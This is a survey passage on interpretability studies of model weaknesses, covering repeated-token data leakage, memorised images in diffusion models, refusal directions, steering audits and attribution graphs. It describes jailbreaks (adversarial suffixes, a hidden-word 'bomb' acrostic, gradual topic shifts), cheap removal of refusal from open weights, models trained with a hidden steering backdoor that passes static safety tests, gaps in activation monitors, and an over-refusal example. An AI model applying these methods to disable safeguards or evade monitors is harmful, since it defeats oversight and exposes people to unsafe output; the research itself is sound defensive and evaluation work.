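Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, inspected the attention weights and early MLP neurons of four open models from the Llama and Mistral families. They traced the failure to attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the positions it can draw on, even when none of them holds anything useful. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, called the attention sink, where it has little effect on the result. They need this sink to write fluently.

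To form an attention sink, the network has to distinguish the first token from the rest. In Llama 2, the heads of the first attention layer give most of their weight to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so each head can attend only to the token itself, which makes that token's vector distinctive. One or two neurons in an early MLP respond to this difference by adding very large values to the vector. Later layers then attend heavily to that position.

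A long run of one word produces the same mark. At each position, a head's output is based on an average of what the available positions supply, written v(j), with weights α(j) that sum to 1:

output = Σ α(j) v(j)

In the first layer, v(j) depends only on which token is at position j. If every position holds the same token, every v(j) equals the same vector v, so the output is v whatever the weights are. This is also the output for that token alone at the start of a text. Other words in the prompt change the result only in proportion to their share of the attention, which shrinks as the run of repeated tokens grows. For example, if all positions had equal weight, a 10-token instruction followed by 990 repetitions would get 1% of the attention. The early neurons then respond to the repeated tokens as they would to a first token, and these tokens draw attention away from the rest of the prompt.

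When Yona and colleagues set these neurons to zero, the extreme values fell for both the first token and the repeated ones, so the same neurons were necessary for the extreme values in both cases.

Yona and colleagues used this explanation to find a new kind of input. In Llama 2, different heads mark different groups of tokens, so the researchers reasoned that tokens from one group might produce the mark without repetition. Short sequences of different tokens from the same group did produce the extreme values. A filter that looks for repeated words would miss these sequences. However, the researchers did not measure how often such sequences make a model leak training text.

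They also wrote a patch that holds the neuron's activation at every later position to its value at the second token, where a sink does not normally form. In their examples, the patched model kept repeating the word. Across three models and five benchmarks, the patch changed scores by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, although Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks.

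The explanation accounts for the failure to repeat much better than for the leak. Yona and colleagues do not know how attention sinks lead a model to write out training text. They showed a possible leak in Pythia, a model with public training data, but the output paraphrased a web page in that data rather than copied it. Some words form no sink in Llama 2 however often they are repeated, and the first layer of the other models works differently. A defender could therefore use the patch against the known attack, but it may not stop every way of extracting training data.

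### Comparing 9.8 with 9.11

In 2024, language models commonly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The research organisation Transluce investigated this error in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, too many for people to examine by hand. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained another language model to describe each neuron from examples of text that activated it. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Transluce's inspection tool used them to group the neurons active on a prompt, and a user could then suppress a group and run the model again.

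Transluce traced the mistake to neurons for dates and Bible verses. Read as a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.8, since 11 September is later than 8 September and verse 9:11 follows verse 9:8. Suppressing the neurons corrected the answer. If this explanation is right, the model should also fail on other pairs of decimals whose order reverses when they are read as dates or verses, and do better on pairs whose order stays the same.

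A user described a similar error, found with the same tool, in a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the organisation's launch announcement. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The active neurons included a group for currency and Indian cities, probably because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. After the user suppressed this group, Llama correctly counted two.

One corrected answer is weak evidence that the suppressed neurons caused the error, because suppressing unrelated neurons might also have changed the answer. A convincing test would use many questions and suppress random groups of neurons of the same size as a control. Suppressing neurons for dates is also a poor permanent fix, because the model presumably needs them to answer questions about dates.

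### Memorised pictures in image generators

Some prompts make an image generator reproduce a picture from its training data, whatever random noise the generator starts from. Midjourney, for example, banned prompts containing the word "Afghan" to stop its system from imitating a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but other prompts could still recreate the photograph.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, inspected the noise predictions of Stable Diffusion. At each step t, the network predicts the noise in the current picture x(t) twice, once with the embedding e of the prompt and once with the embedding e₀ of an empty prompt. The difference shows how strongly the prompt is steering the picture. Averaged over N steps, its size is

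d = (1/N) × Σ ‖ε(x(t), e) − ε(x(t), e₀)‖

where ε is the predicted noise. With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise has a large influence on the layout and colours of the finished picture. With a memorised prompt it hardly matters, because the text steers every run towards the same picture, so d is large.

Wen and colleagues tested this on 500 memorised prompts and 2,000 others. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts, d identified 76% of the memorised ones after a single step, in about 0.2 seconds. An existing approach, which compared 32 finished pictures for each prompt, identified 53% and took 79 seconds.

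They then used gradients to score how much each token in the prompt contributed to d. In their examples, changing the two highest-scoring tokens largely stopped the copying, while changing lower-scoring tokens did not, even when these included the artist's name. Some of the high-scoring tokens were symbols or words that seem trivial, which may help explain why banning an obvious word fails.

To repair this weakness, the operator can adjust a prompt's embedding to reduce d before generating the picture. Developers can instead skip training examples for which d becomes too large, which made training take about 10% longer. Neither repair helps much once a model is public, because users can switch off the adjustment and retraining is expensive.

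Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, wanted a repair inside the weights. They searched the layers through which information from the prompt enters the image network. For each memorised prompt, they compared every neuron's activation a with its mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary prompts:

z = (a − μ)/σ

They switched off neurons with extreme values of z, lowering the threshold until the copying stopped. They then switched the neurons back on one at a time and kept only those that the model needed for copying.

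For exact copies, the median number of neurons left was four, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. Switching these neurons off reduced the median similarity between the generated and original pictures from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 0.80. The quality of other pictures hardly changed even with 750 neurons off. Pictures that copied only part of an original were harder to trace. Their median was 21 neurons, and about a third of the prompts involved 50 or more.

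Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that a few neurons were responsible for memorising particular pictures. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) later cast doubt on this in *Finding DoRI*. They switched off the neurons and then searched for new text embeddings that would bring the pictures back. With the neurons off, the model still reproduced 20% of the exactly memorised pictures from the original captions, and 99% from the new embeddings. The same search almost never reproduced pictures that the model had not memorised, so the search itself was not supplying the pictures.

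For one picture, Kowalczuk and colleagues started the search from 100 random embeddings. Every search found an embedding that produced the picture, but these embeddings remained scattered, and their activations differed about as much as those for different pictures. The neurons found with the original caption were therefore necessary for copying the picture from that caption, but the model could also copy it in other ways. Hintersdorf and colleagues had noted that the neurons trigger the copying while other parts of the network carry it out.

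The new search shows that the picture is still in the weights after the repair. It needs the model's weights and the original picture, so an outsider cannot use it to discover unknown training data. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a different repair worked much better. They retrained the whole network on embeddings that triggered the copying, with similar but different pictures as targets. Afterwards, their search reproduced only 2% of the memorised pictures, and image quality did not decline.

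Most of this evidence comes from old versions of Stable Diffusion. Developers of later models removed more duplicates from their training data, and Kowalczuk and colleagues say that version 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts. *Broken Memories* (2026) still uses 500 of these prompts to test detection. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) reports that detection methods perform much worse when a model has memorised only part of a picture.

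### Why these weaknesses were easier to find

Four of the five investigations began with a visible oddity in a model's behaviour, such as a garbled word or a copied photograph. In the CLIP work, the misread labels came later, when the researchers tested what they had already learned about the model. Because the other researchers started with a visible oddity, they could quickly test a possible cause by changing one part of the model or prompt and checking whether the oddity disappeared. This test can't be used on a weakness that hasn't yet produced a strange output.

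The researchers also had few parts to search. Land and Bartolo could rank a whole vocabulary by one number and test the top 2%, and Hintersdorf and colleagues needed to search only seven layers. But this kind of search can find a cause only in the parts examined, and the memorised pictures show that even after a successful intervention, a model can still have other ways to produce the same output.

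Sometimes no single neuron corresponds to something a model has learned. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the activations encoded this information as a direction or some more complex structure.

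## Directions inside the model: refusal and steering audits (from 2023)

A model may represent a concept as a direction even when no single neuron corresponds to it. A direction is a fixed combination of many numbers in the activation vector, much as north-east combines north and east. Investigators can look for one using examples of the concept instead of searching the network part by part. From 2023, researchers used this approach to study why chatbots refuse harmful requests and how disguised requests still get answers.

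### Finding and reading a direction

The usual method compares two sets of prompts that differ in the concept of interest, such as harmful and harmless requests. The investigator runs the model on both sets, records the activation h at the same layer and position each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

Dividing r by its length gives a vector r̂ of length 1. The projection of a new prompt's activation onto r̂ then measures how strongly the prompt expresses the concept:

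s = r̂·h

Suppose activations contained only two numbers, with an average of (3, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 5) for harmless ones. Then r = (2, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0), so harmful requests average 3 along this direction and harmless ones average 1. A harmful request disguised as fiction produces (1.2, 7) and scores 1.2. If this direction controls refusal, the model will treat the request as harmless and answer it. A defender could then look for other disguises that lower the same score.

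To test whether the direction controls refusal, investigators steer the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. Adding r to a harmless request's activation raises its score from 1 to 3. They can also remove the direction altogether:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

This sets the score to 0 and leaves the second number unchanged. If the direction controls refusal, adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones.

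In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues popularised a different way of finding directions, called representation engineering. They formed contrasting pairs of prompts, subtracted one activation from the other within each pair, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. PCA doesn't identify which end of this axis represents the concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the end that correlates with the concept's labels. Another option is to train a linear probe and use its weights as the direction. These methods can return different directions from the same prompts.

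### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the difference of averages to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. Chat programs mark the end of the user's message with a few fixed tokens, and the researchers calculated a candidate direction at each of these tokens in every layer. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

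Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

With the direction removed, most of the models scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

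The direction also helped explain how the meaningless suffixes that Zou and colleagues had used to jailbreak chatbots worked. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, harmful requests scored high on the refusal direction. Adding a random suffix hardly changed their scores, but an effective suffix lowered them to about the level of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues traced the drop to eight attention heads that normally drew information from the harmful instruction but attended mostly to the suffix when it was present. They examined only one suffix on one small model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

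*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that the original experiments were also in English. Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists and acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The original study's prompts could not show what the direction represented, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

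Harmful requests had similar activations at the last token of the user's request, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last of the fixed tokens that follow the request, activations were instead similar among the requests that the model refused, including harmless ones. Leaving out the fixed tokens reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. Adding either could make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical opening for a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly",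 consistent with the model now classing the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The disguised request's low score of 1.2 on the refusal direction explains why the model answered, but the model may still have represented the request as harmful. Suppose that harmful requests average 4 on the harmfulness direction and harmless ones average 0. If the disguised request scores 3.5, the model has recognized it as harmful but has not refused, and a monitor that reads the harmfulness direction could block it. If it scores 0.3, that monitor will miss it too, and the developer needs to train the model to recognize disguised requests as harmful.

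Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of failure. Suffixes and elaborate role-play templates usually suppressed the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score itself.

The researchers built a monitor, Latent Guard, that compares a request's activation with the average activations of harmful and harmless requests. They tested it against Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Among persuasive prompts that had jailbroken a model, Latent Guard detected 41.6 to 75%, depending on the model, while Llama Guard detected 0 to 17.8%. But on Qwen2, Latent Guard caught only 53.5% of successful role-play templates, while Llama Guard caught 91.4%. When the researchers trained models on up to 400 examples of answering harmful requests, the models began to comply, but Latent Guard's readings hardly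 changed. The training had apparently affected refusal much more than the recognition of harm.

### More than one way to switch off refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction was enough to control refusal, but their result does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, using gradients to adjust candidate directions. They optimized each candidate so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

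They found whole groups of directions that worked. In every model they tested, up to five perpendicular vectors b₁ to b₅ formed a cone, and they tested mixtures of the form

r = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c₅b₅, with no c below 0

Most mixtures disabled refusal to some extent, although more of them failed as the number of vectors rose.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the score on the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers combine the activations nonlinearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter criterion: removing either direction must leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this criterion and still affected refusal. Removing four or more of them together from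 Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers than removing the original direction.

A defender who protects or monitors only the original direction could therefore miss an attack on another one. Refusal probably depends on several independent directions at once, so that losing any of them weakens it. If they were backups for one another, removing one would have little effect while the rest still worked. However, the researchers used the original direction to generate the target answers for all their searches, and they note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

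*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction may be an adequate description for a developer who wants to adjust how often a model refuses, but it is less adequate for someone who has to find every way of disabling refusal.

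### Steering models to test their safety

If one intervention can disable refusal, the proportion of requests that a model answers under steering might serve as a measure of its safety. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, developed a general method for finding and steering concepts, and the journal Science published a later version in 2026. They train a nonlinear predictor f to tell from an activation whether a concept is present. They then calculate f's gradient g at each of n training examples and average the products of each gradient with itself:

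M = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ

The top eigenvector of M is the direction along which changes in the activation affect the prediction most. If f depends on only one direction, every gradient points along it, and so does the top eigenvector. The program uses M to weight differences between activations by how much they affect the prediction, then retrains f and repeats. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough.

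The same directions can also detect a concept. On HaluEval, a collection of true and fabricated answers, nonlinear predictors that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B were right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that the researchers asked for a judgement. The comparison favours the predictors because they were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset. Logistic regression on the same activations reached 93.5%, so the nonlinear method added little on this task.

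*Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) used steering to audit eight open models from Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and Microsoft. It compared representation engineering with the method of Beaglehole and colleagues, which it calls universal steering. With either method, the model continues to refuse if the steering is too weak and produces gibberish if it is too strong. For each model, a search program used ten harmful queries to find the strength that produced the most compliance. The researchers then applied that strength to 100 new queries.

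| Model | Compliance under universal steering | Compliance under representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

The two methods disagree so much that neither can show that a model is robust. An auditor who used only universal steering would have found that Phi-4 3.8B complied with one query in 100, and might have called it one of the safest models. Representation engineering made the same model comply with 67. The results for Phi-4 14B are reversed. Chance does not explain these differences, because a method that produces no compliance on 100 queries is unlikely to have a true rate above about 3%, yet the other method reached 55% on the same model. A low score may therefore mean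 that the method is weak. The methods also steer different sets of layers, so the results do not show whether one found a better direction or applied it in more effective places.

The two zeros for GPT-oss 120B call for the same caution. The search found no steering strength at which the model complied, and the model went straight from refusing to producing gibberish. It may be truly resistant, or there may be an effective direction that neither method found.

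Every score depends on the judgement of one model, xAI's Grok-4, because GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to act as judges. Grok-4 also generated the queries, which the researchers then filtered. It counted one reply about counterfeiting money as compliance, even though the reply contained little more than advice to use a fake bill. The scores measure how often refusal breaks down, so a high score can include answers that give no useful help.

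A model may also recover from steering by itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrected itself when steering pushed it off topic. They tested only harmless distractions. A compressed version of the same model was among the most steerable in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, so this ability evidently did not protect it there.

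### Models that pass every static test

The audit of eight models left open whether steering can reveal a weakness that other tests miss. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately creating such a weakness. They trained altered versions of three open models, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when someone added a small, fixed vector at one middle layer. Additional terms in the training loss kept the altered versions' ordinary outputs close to those of the original models, which the researchers call bases.

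They then ran static tests, which observe a model without changing it. The altered models were at least as safe as their bases on direct harmful requests. Jailbreak success rose for Llama and fell for Gemma, so it was not a consistent warning sign. The researchers also trained a probe on each base's activations to separate refusals from harmful answers. It worked almost perfectly on both the base and altered models, with scores that differed by at most 0.002. Similar probes have detected some planted backdoors. Attackers can train a model to fool a probe, but nobody had done so here.

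Jiang and colleagues then searched for a separate perturbation for each prompt. They limited its size to that of the planted vector but did not give the search program the vector's direction. In each table cell, the first figure is for the base model and the second is for the altered model.

| Model | Harmful requests answered normally | Answered under the perturbation | Harmful training steps needed for 80% compliance |
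|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0%, 0% | 3%, 54% | 10, 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2%, 0% | 9%, 86% | 16.7, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13%, 5% | 48%, 82% | 25, 5 |

Random perturbations within the same limit produced compliance on at most 12% of prompts, so arbitrary damage to the activations does not explain the results. The researchers also copied the altered models' activations from the targeted layer into the base models. The base models then complied with 17 to 55% of requests, compared with 0 to 13% when they received their own activations. The altered activations were therefore enough to make an ordinary model comply in many cases.

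Jiang and colleagues define the audit gap as the difference between what static tests certify and what an intervention reveals. Their models show that a large gap is possible, but not that it is common. In an audit of four released, safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5 7B differed clearly from its random control. It complied with 16 of 60 prompts when steered, compared with 8 when pushed in a random direction.

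Comparing an altered model with its base also matters. The unaltered Qwen model gave way on 48% of prompts, almost as often as the altered Gemma. An auditor with only one model's score could not tell whether somebody had planted a weakness or ordinary safety training had left the model easy to push.

### From steerable to vulnerable

Steering can set activations to values that no prompt would produce. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the developers of universal steering, told MIT News that the method activates concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". If he is right, a harmful answer obtained by steering shows that the model contains the relevant material, but not that an outsider could get it with a prompt.

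This distinction offers little protection for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads them can change the activations or permanently edit the weights so that the model never produces the refusal direction. For these models, high compliance under steering is direct evidence of a vulnerability.

Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B were about equally easy to break for an attacker who had the weights, but Llama 2 was much harder to break for one who could only write prompts. They removed each model's refusal direction and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Llama 2 complied with 22.6% of requests with the system prompt and 79.9% without it, while Qwen complied with 79.2% and 74.8%. Someone who runs Llama 2 on their own computer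 can leave out the system prompt, so the 22.6% figure understates how vulnerable the released weights are. Human-written jailbreaks, tested with the system prompt in place, succeeded on only 0.1% of requests to Llama 2 and 28.4% of requests to Qwen.

Other experiments suggest a partial connection between steering and prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues trained suffixes to suppress one of their independent directions, and these jailbroke the model on 36% of requests, about as often as removing the direction from the activations did. Jiang and colleagues ran a suffix search on both versions of Llama, which succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful requests to the altered model and 16% to the base model. So the weakness inside the altered model also made it easier to attack through the prompt, at least in the one architecture they tested.

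Both searches needed access to the model's weights, even though the attacks they produced were ordinary text. A user of a closed service would have to search on an open model and hope the suffix transferred, as some of Zou and colleagues' suffixes did. For a closed model, steering results can suggest where to look for prompt attacks, but someone still has to find a prompt that works.

### Publishing methods that attackers can use

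A procedure that shows defenders where refusal depends on a few directions gives the same information to anyone who wants to disable refusal. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of research on model internals. Arditi and colleagues' method can remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing and requires no examples of harmful answers.

Arditi and colleagues reply that attackers could already remove refusal from open models by further training, so the new method lowers the barrier only slightly. This argument is convincing about attackers who know how to train a model, but less convincing about those who do not, since the new method's main advantage is its simplicity.

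Independent scrutiny is a better justification. The project began in a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, and its lead author listed no institution. If developers were the only people able to do such work, the public might not have learned how easily users can remove refusal from open models, and policymakers might have continued to treat refusal as a meaningful safeguard. The research has also produced defences, including Latent Guard.

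Researchers can reduce the risk through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer about a weakness privately and publish the details after it is fixed. This suits a specific attack on a hosted service, where the operator can fix the weakness for all users at once. It helps much less against a general method that works on model weights people have already downloaded, because the developer can't recall the copies.

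Layered defences have a similar limit. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining output filters with tests of the model's internals, because a filter can catch a harmful answer even after refusal has failed. But people who run an open model on their own machines can leave the filter out. Steering tests are therefore most useful before such a model is released, while the developer can still retrain it or withhold the weights.

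## Tracing a failure through features and circuits (from 2023)

Steering tests only concepts that the investigator already has in mind, such as refusal. From 2023, researchers tried to find out which other concepts a model uses and how one leads to the next. They split activations into features, patterns meant to represent one concept each, and traced how the features influenced one another on the way to an output. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular task.

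### Superposition

Polysemanticity is the mixing of unrelated concepts in a single neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic and Harvard proposed that it results from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at the same time.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers but stores five features, as vectors of length 1 spaced 72° apart. Each feature's reading is the projection of the activation onto its vector. If one feature is active, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. Later layers can recover the right feature by ignoring every reading below, say, 0.4. But if the two neighbours of an absent feature are active together, the absent feature's reading is 0.62 and the active ones' are only 0.19,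 so later layers using the same threshold detect the absent feature and miss both active ones.

An attacker could in principle look for inputs that cause this kind of interference. The researchers found evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause errors.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to separate the overlapping features again. It is a small network that researchers train on activations collected from the model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations f, and its decoder rebuilds h from them:

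f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and m is usually many times larger than the number of entries in h. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so only a few are above zero for any one input. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a very small language model with 512 MLP neurons. They obtained more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to a recognisable subject such as DNA sequences or legal text.

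The penalty also makes the estimated feature values too small. If only one feature is active and its true value is a, the loss for an estimate f is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a true value of 1 comes out as 0.9. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising all of them.

An SAE describes an activation without showing what computed it. A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the input x of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output:

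L = ‖MLP(x) − c − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

A transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP. Thousands of neurons may contribute to the MLP's output at once, but the transcoder approximates that output with a small number of features that a person can examine.

### Building an attribution graph

Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to build attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They run the model on one prompt and put transcoders in place of the MLPs. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real one, they add the difference as an error node, so that the final output stays the same. They also fix the attention weights at the values recorded on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of earlier activations, and the contribution of feature i to feature j is

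w(i→j) = aᵢ × ∂uⱼ/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and uⱼ is the input to feature j before the ReLU. A feature with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 contributes 0.6.

Even a short prompt can activate thousands of features, so a program prunes the graph. It adds up each node's influence on the output along every path and keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to cover a chosen share of the total, such as 80%. It then prunes the edges in a similar way. Researchers read text that activates the remaining features, name them and group features with similar roles.

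The graph describes a version of the model with transcoders in it, and this version may work differently from the original. Researchers therefore suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The graph cannot explain why an attention head drew on one word rather than another, because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

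### A faulty attention head

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), an early security study, traced errors to whole attention heads without using learned features. It examined GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, on the narrow task of completing three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", for example, the model had to supply the "O".

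The researchers located the circuit with activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt but replaced one head's output with what it produced when the third word was different. They then measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the best wrong letter. Three of the model's 144 heads mattered most. Further tests suggested that these heads attended to the third word and copied its capital letter. They had already mapped the circuit in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024).

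To find failures, García-Carrasco and colleagues used gradients to replace the third word with other nouns until the model chose the wrong letter, and collected 1,000 failing acronyms. Words beginning with A were about six times as common in these acronyms as in the original data, and words beginning with S about three times. The researchers then calculated how much each head added to each letter's score by multiplying its output by the letter's output embedding. One of the three heads contributed most to the errors, and for both A and S it pushed the model towards Q.

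The researchers used failing inputs from the gradient search to find the faulty head. Knowledge of the circuit only narrowed down where to look. Their explanation predicts that the model will often fail on other acronyms whose third letter is A or S, and that Q will be a common wrong answer. However, they did not test this on new acronyms or alter the head to see whether the errors stopped.

### A jailbreak and a false answer in Claude

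In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model from 2024. They used a dictionary of 30 million features.

One case was a jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a harmless-looking sentence. The prompt told the model to put the letters together and explain how to make the result. When a user openly asks for bomb-making instructions, features for harmful requests activate and lead to a refusal. With the hidden word, the model wrote "BOMB", began to answer, and refused only in its next sentence.

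The graph shows why the model was slow to refuse. While the model processed the prompt, separate groups of features extracted each initial and raised the score of the matching letter. No feature represented the whole word, so little activated the features for harmful requests. The model could read the word as input only after writing it, and by then the instruction to explain how to make it was already driving the next tokens. Once the model had begun a sentence, features that favour grammatical continuation kept the sentence going, so the first good opportunity to refuse came at its end.

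If this account is right, other puzzles that require the model to assemble a forbidden word should also delay refusal, and the harmful part of the answer should grow if the model cannot finish its sentence. Lindsey and colleagues tested the second prediction by preventing the model from using punctuation, and the harmful answer did get longer. A developer could respond by training the model to stop mid-sentence.

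The other case concerns invented facts. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it replied that it had no record of him. The graphs showed that "can't answer" features are active by default whenever the model responds to a user. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress that default. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

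A false answer can then arise when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues think the familiar name switched off the model's default refusal. If they are right, invented answers should be most common for obscure facts about well-known people, and the model should sometimes decline questions about obscure people even when it could answer correctly. A defender could test both predictions with prompts alone.

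In both cases, the interventions changed the output in the expected direction, which is much better evidence than the graph alone. But each account is based on a few prompts to one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

### Comparing jailbroken and harmless prompts

An investigator has to compare the graphs of several jailbreaks to find what they have in common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) paired 30 attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat with harmless prompts. The attacks included injected instructions, role play and changes of subject. For each pair, the researchers built two graphs from the first six of the model's 32 layers, matched similar features, and measured the differences in four ways.

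For the fourth measure, path rerouting, they multiplied the edge weights along a path to get its strength A. They then averaged the relative change over the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph:

R = |A(attack) − A(harmless)| / A(harmless)

Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with success, first in the main analysis and then in a repeat that used 16 layers.

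| Measure | What it captures | Correlation, 6 layers | Correlation, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | Share of features without a match | 0.210 | −0.119 |
| Safety suppression | Features that lose more than half their activation | −0.127 | −0.180 |
| Attack emergence | Features that appear only under attack | 0.163 | −0.111 |
| Path rerouting | Change in the strength of the main paths | 0.461 | 0.213 |

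Path rerouting was the only measure with a statistically significant correlation (p = 0.010), and only in the six-layer analysis. All four successful attacks moved from an innocent subject through a linking idea to a harmful one, for example from cooking to chemistry to explosives. Of the 11 attacks of this type, the four that succeeded had rerouting scores of at least 0.88, and the seven that failed had scores of at most 0.67. All 16 attacks that used injected instructions, personas, special modes or hypothetical framings failed. These results suggest this model is more vulnerable to gradual changes of subject than to direct orders. However, Wagle and colleagues chose the cutoff between successful and failed attacks after seeing the scores and did not test it on new attacks of the same type.

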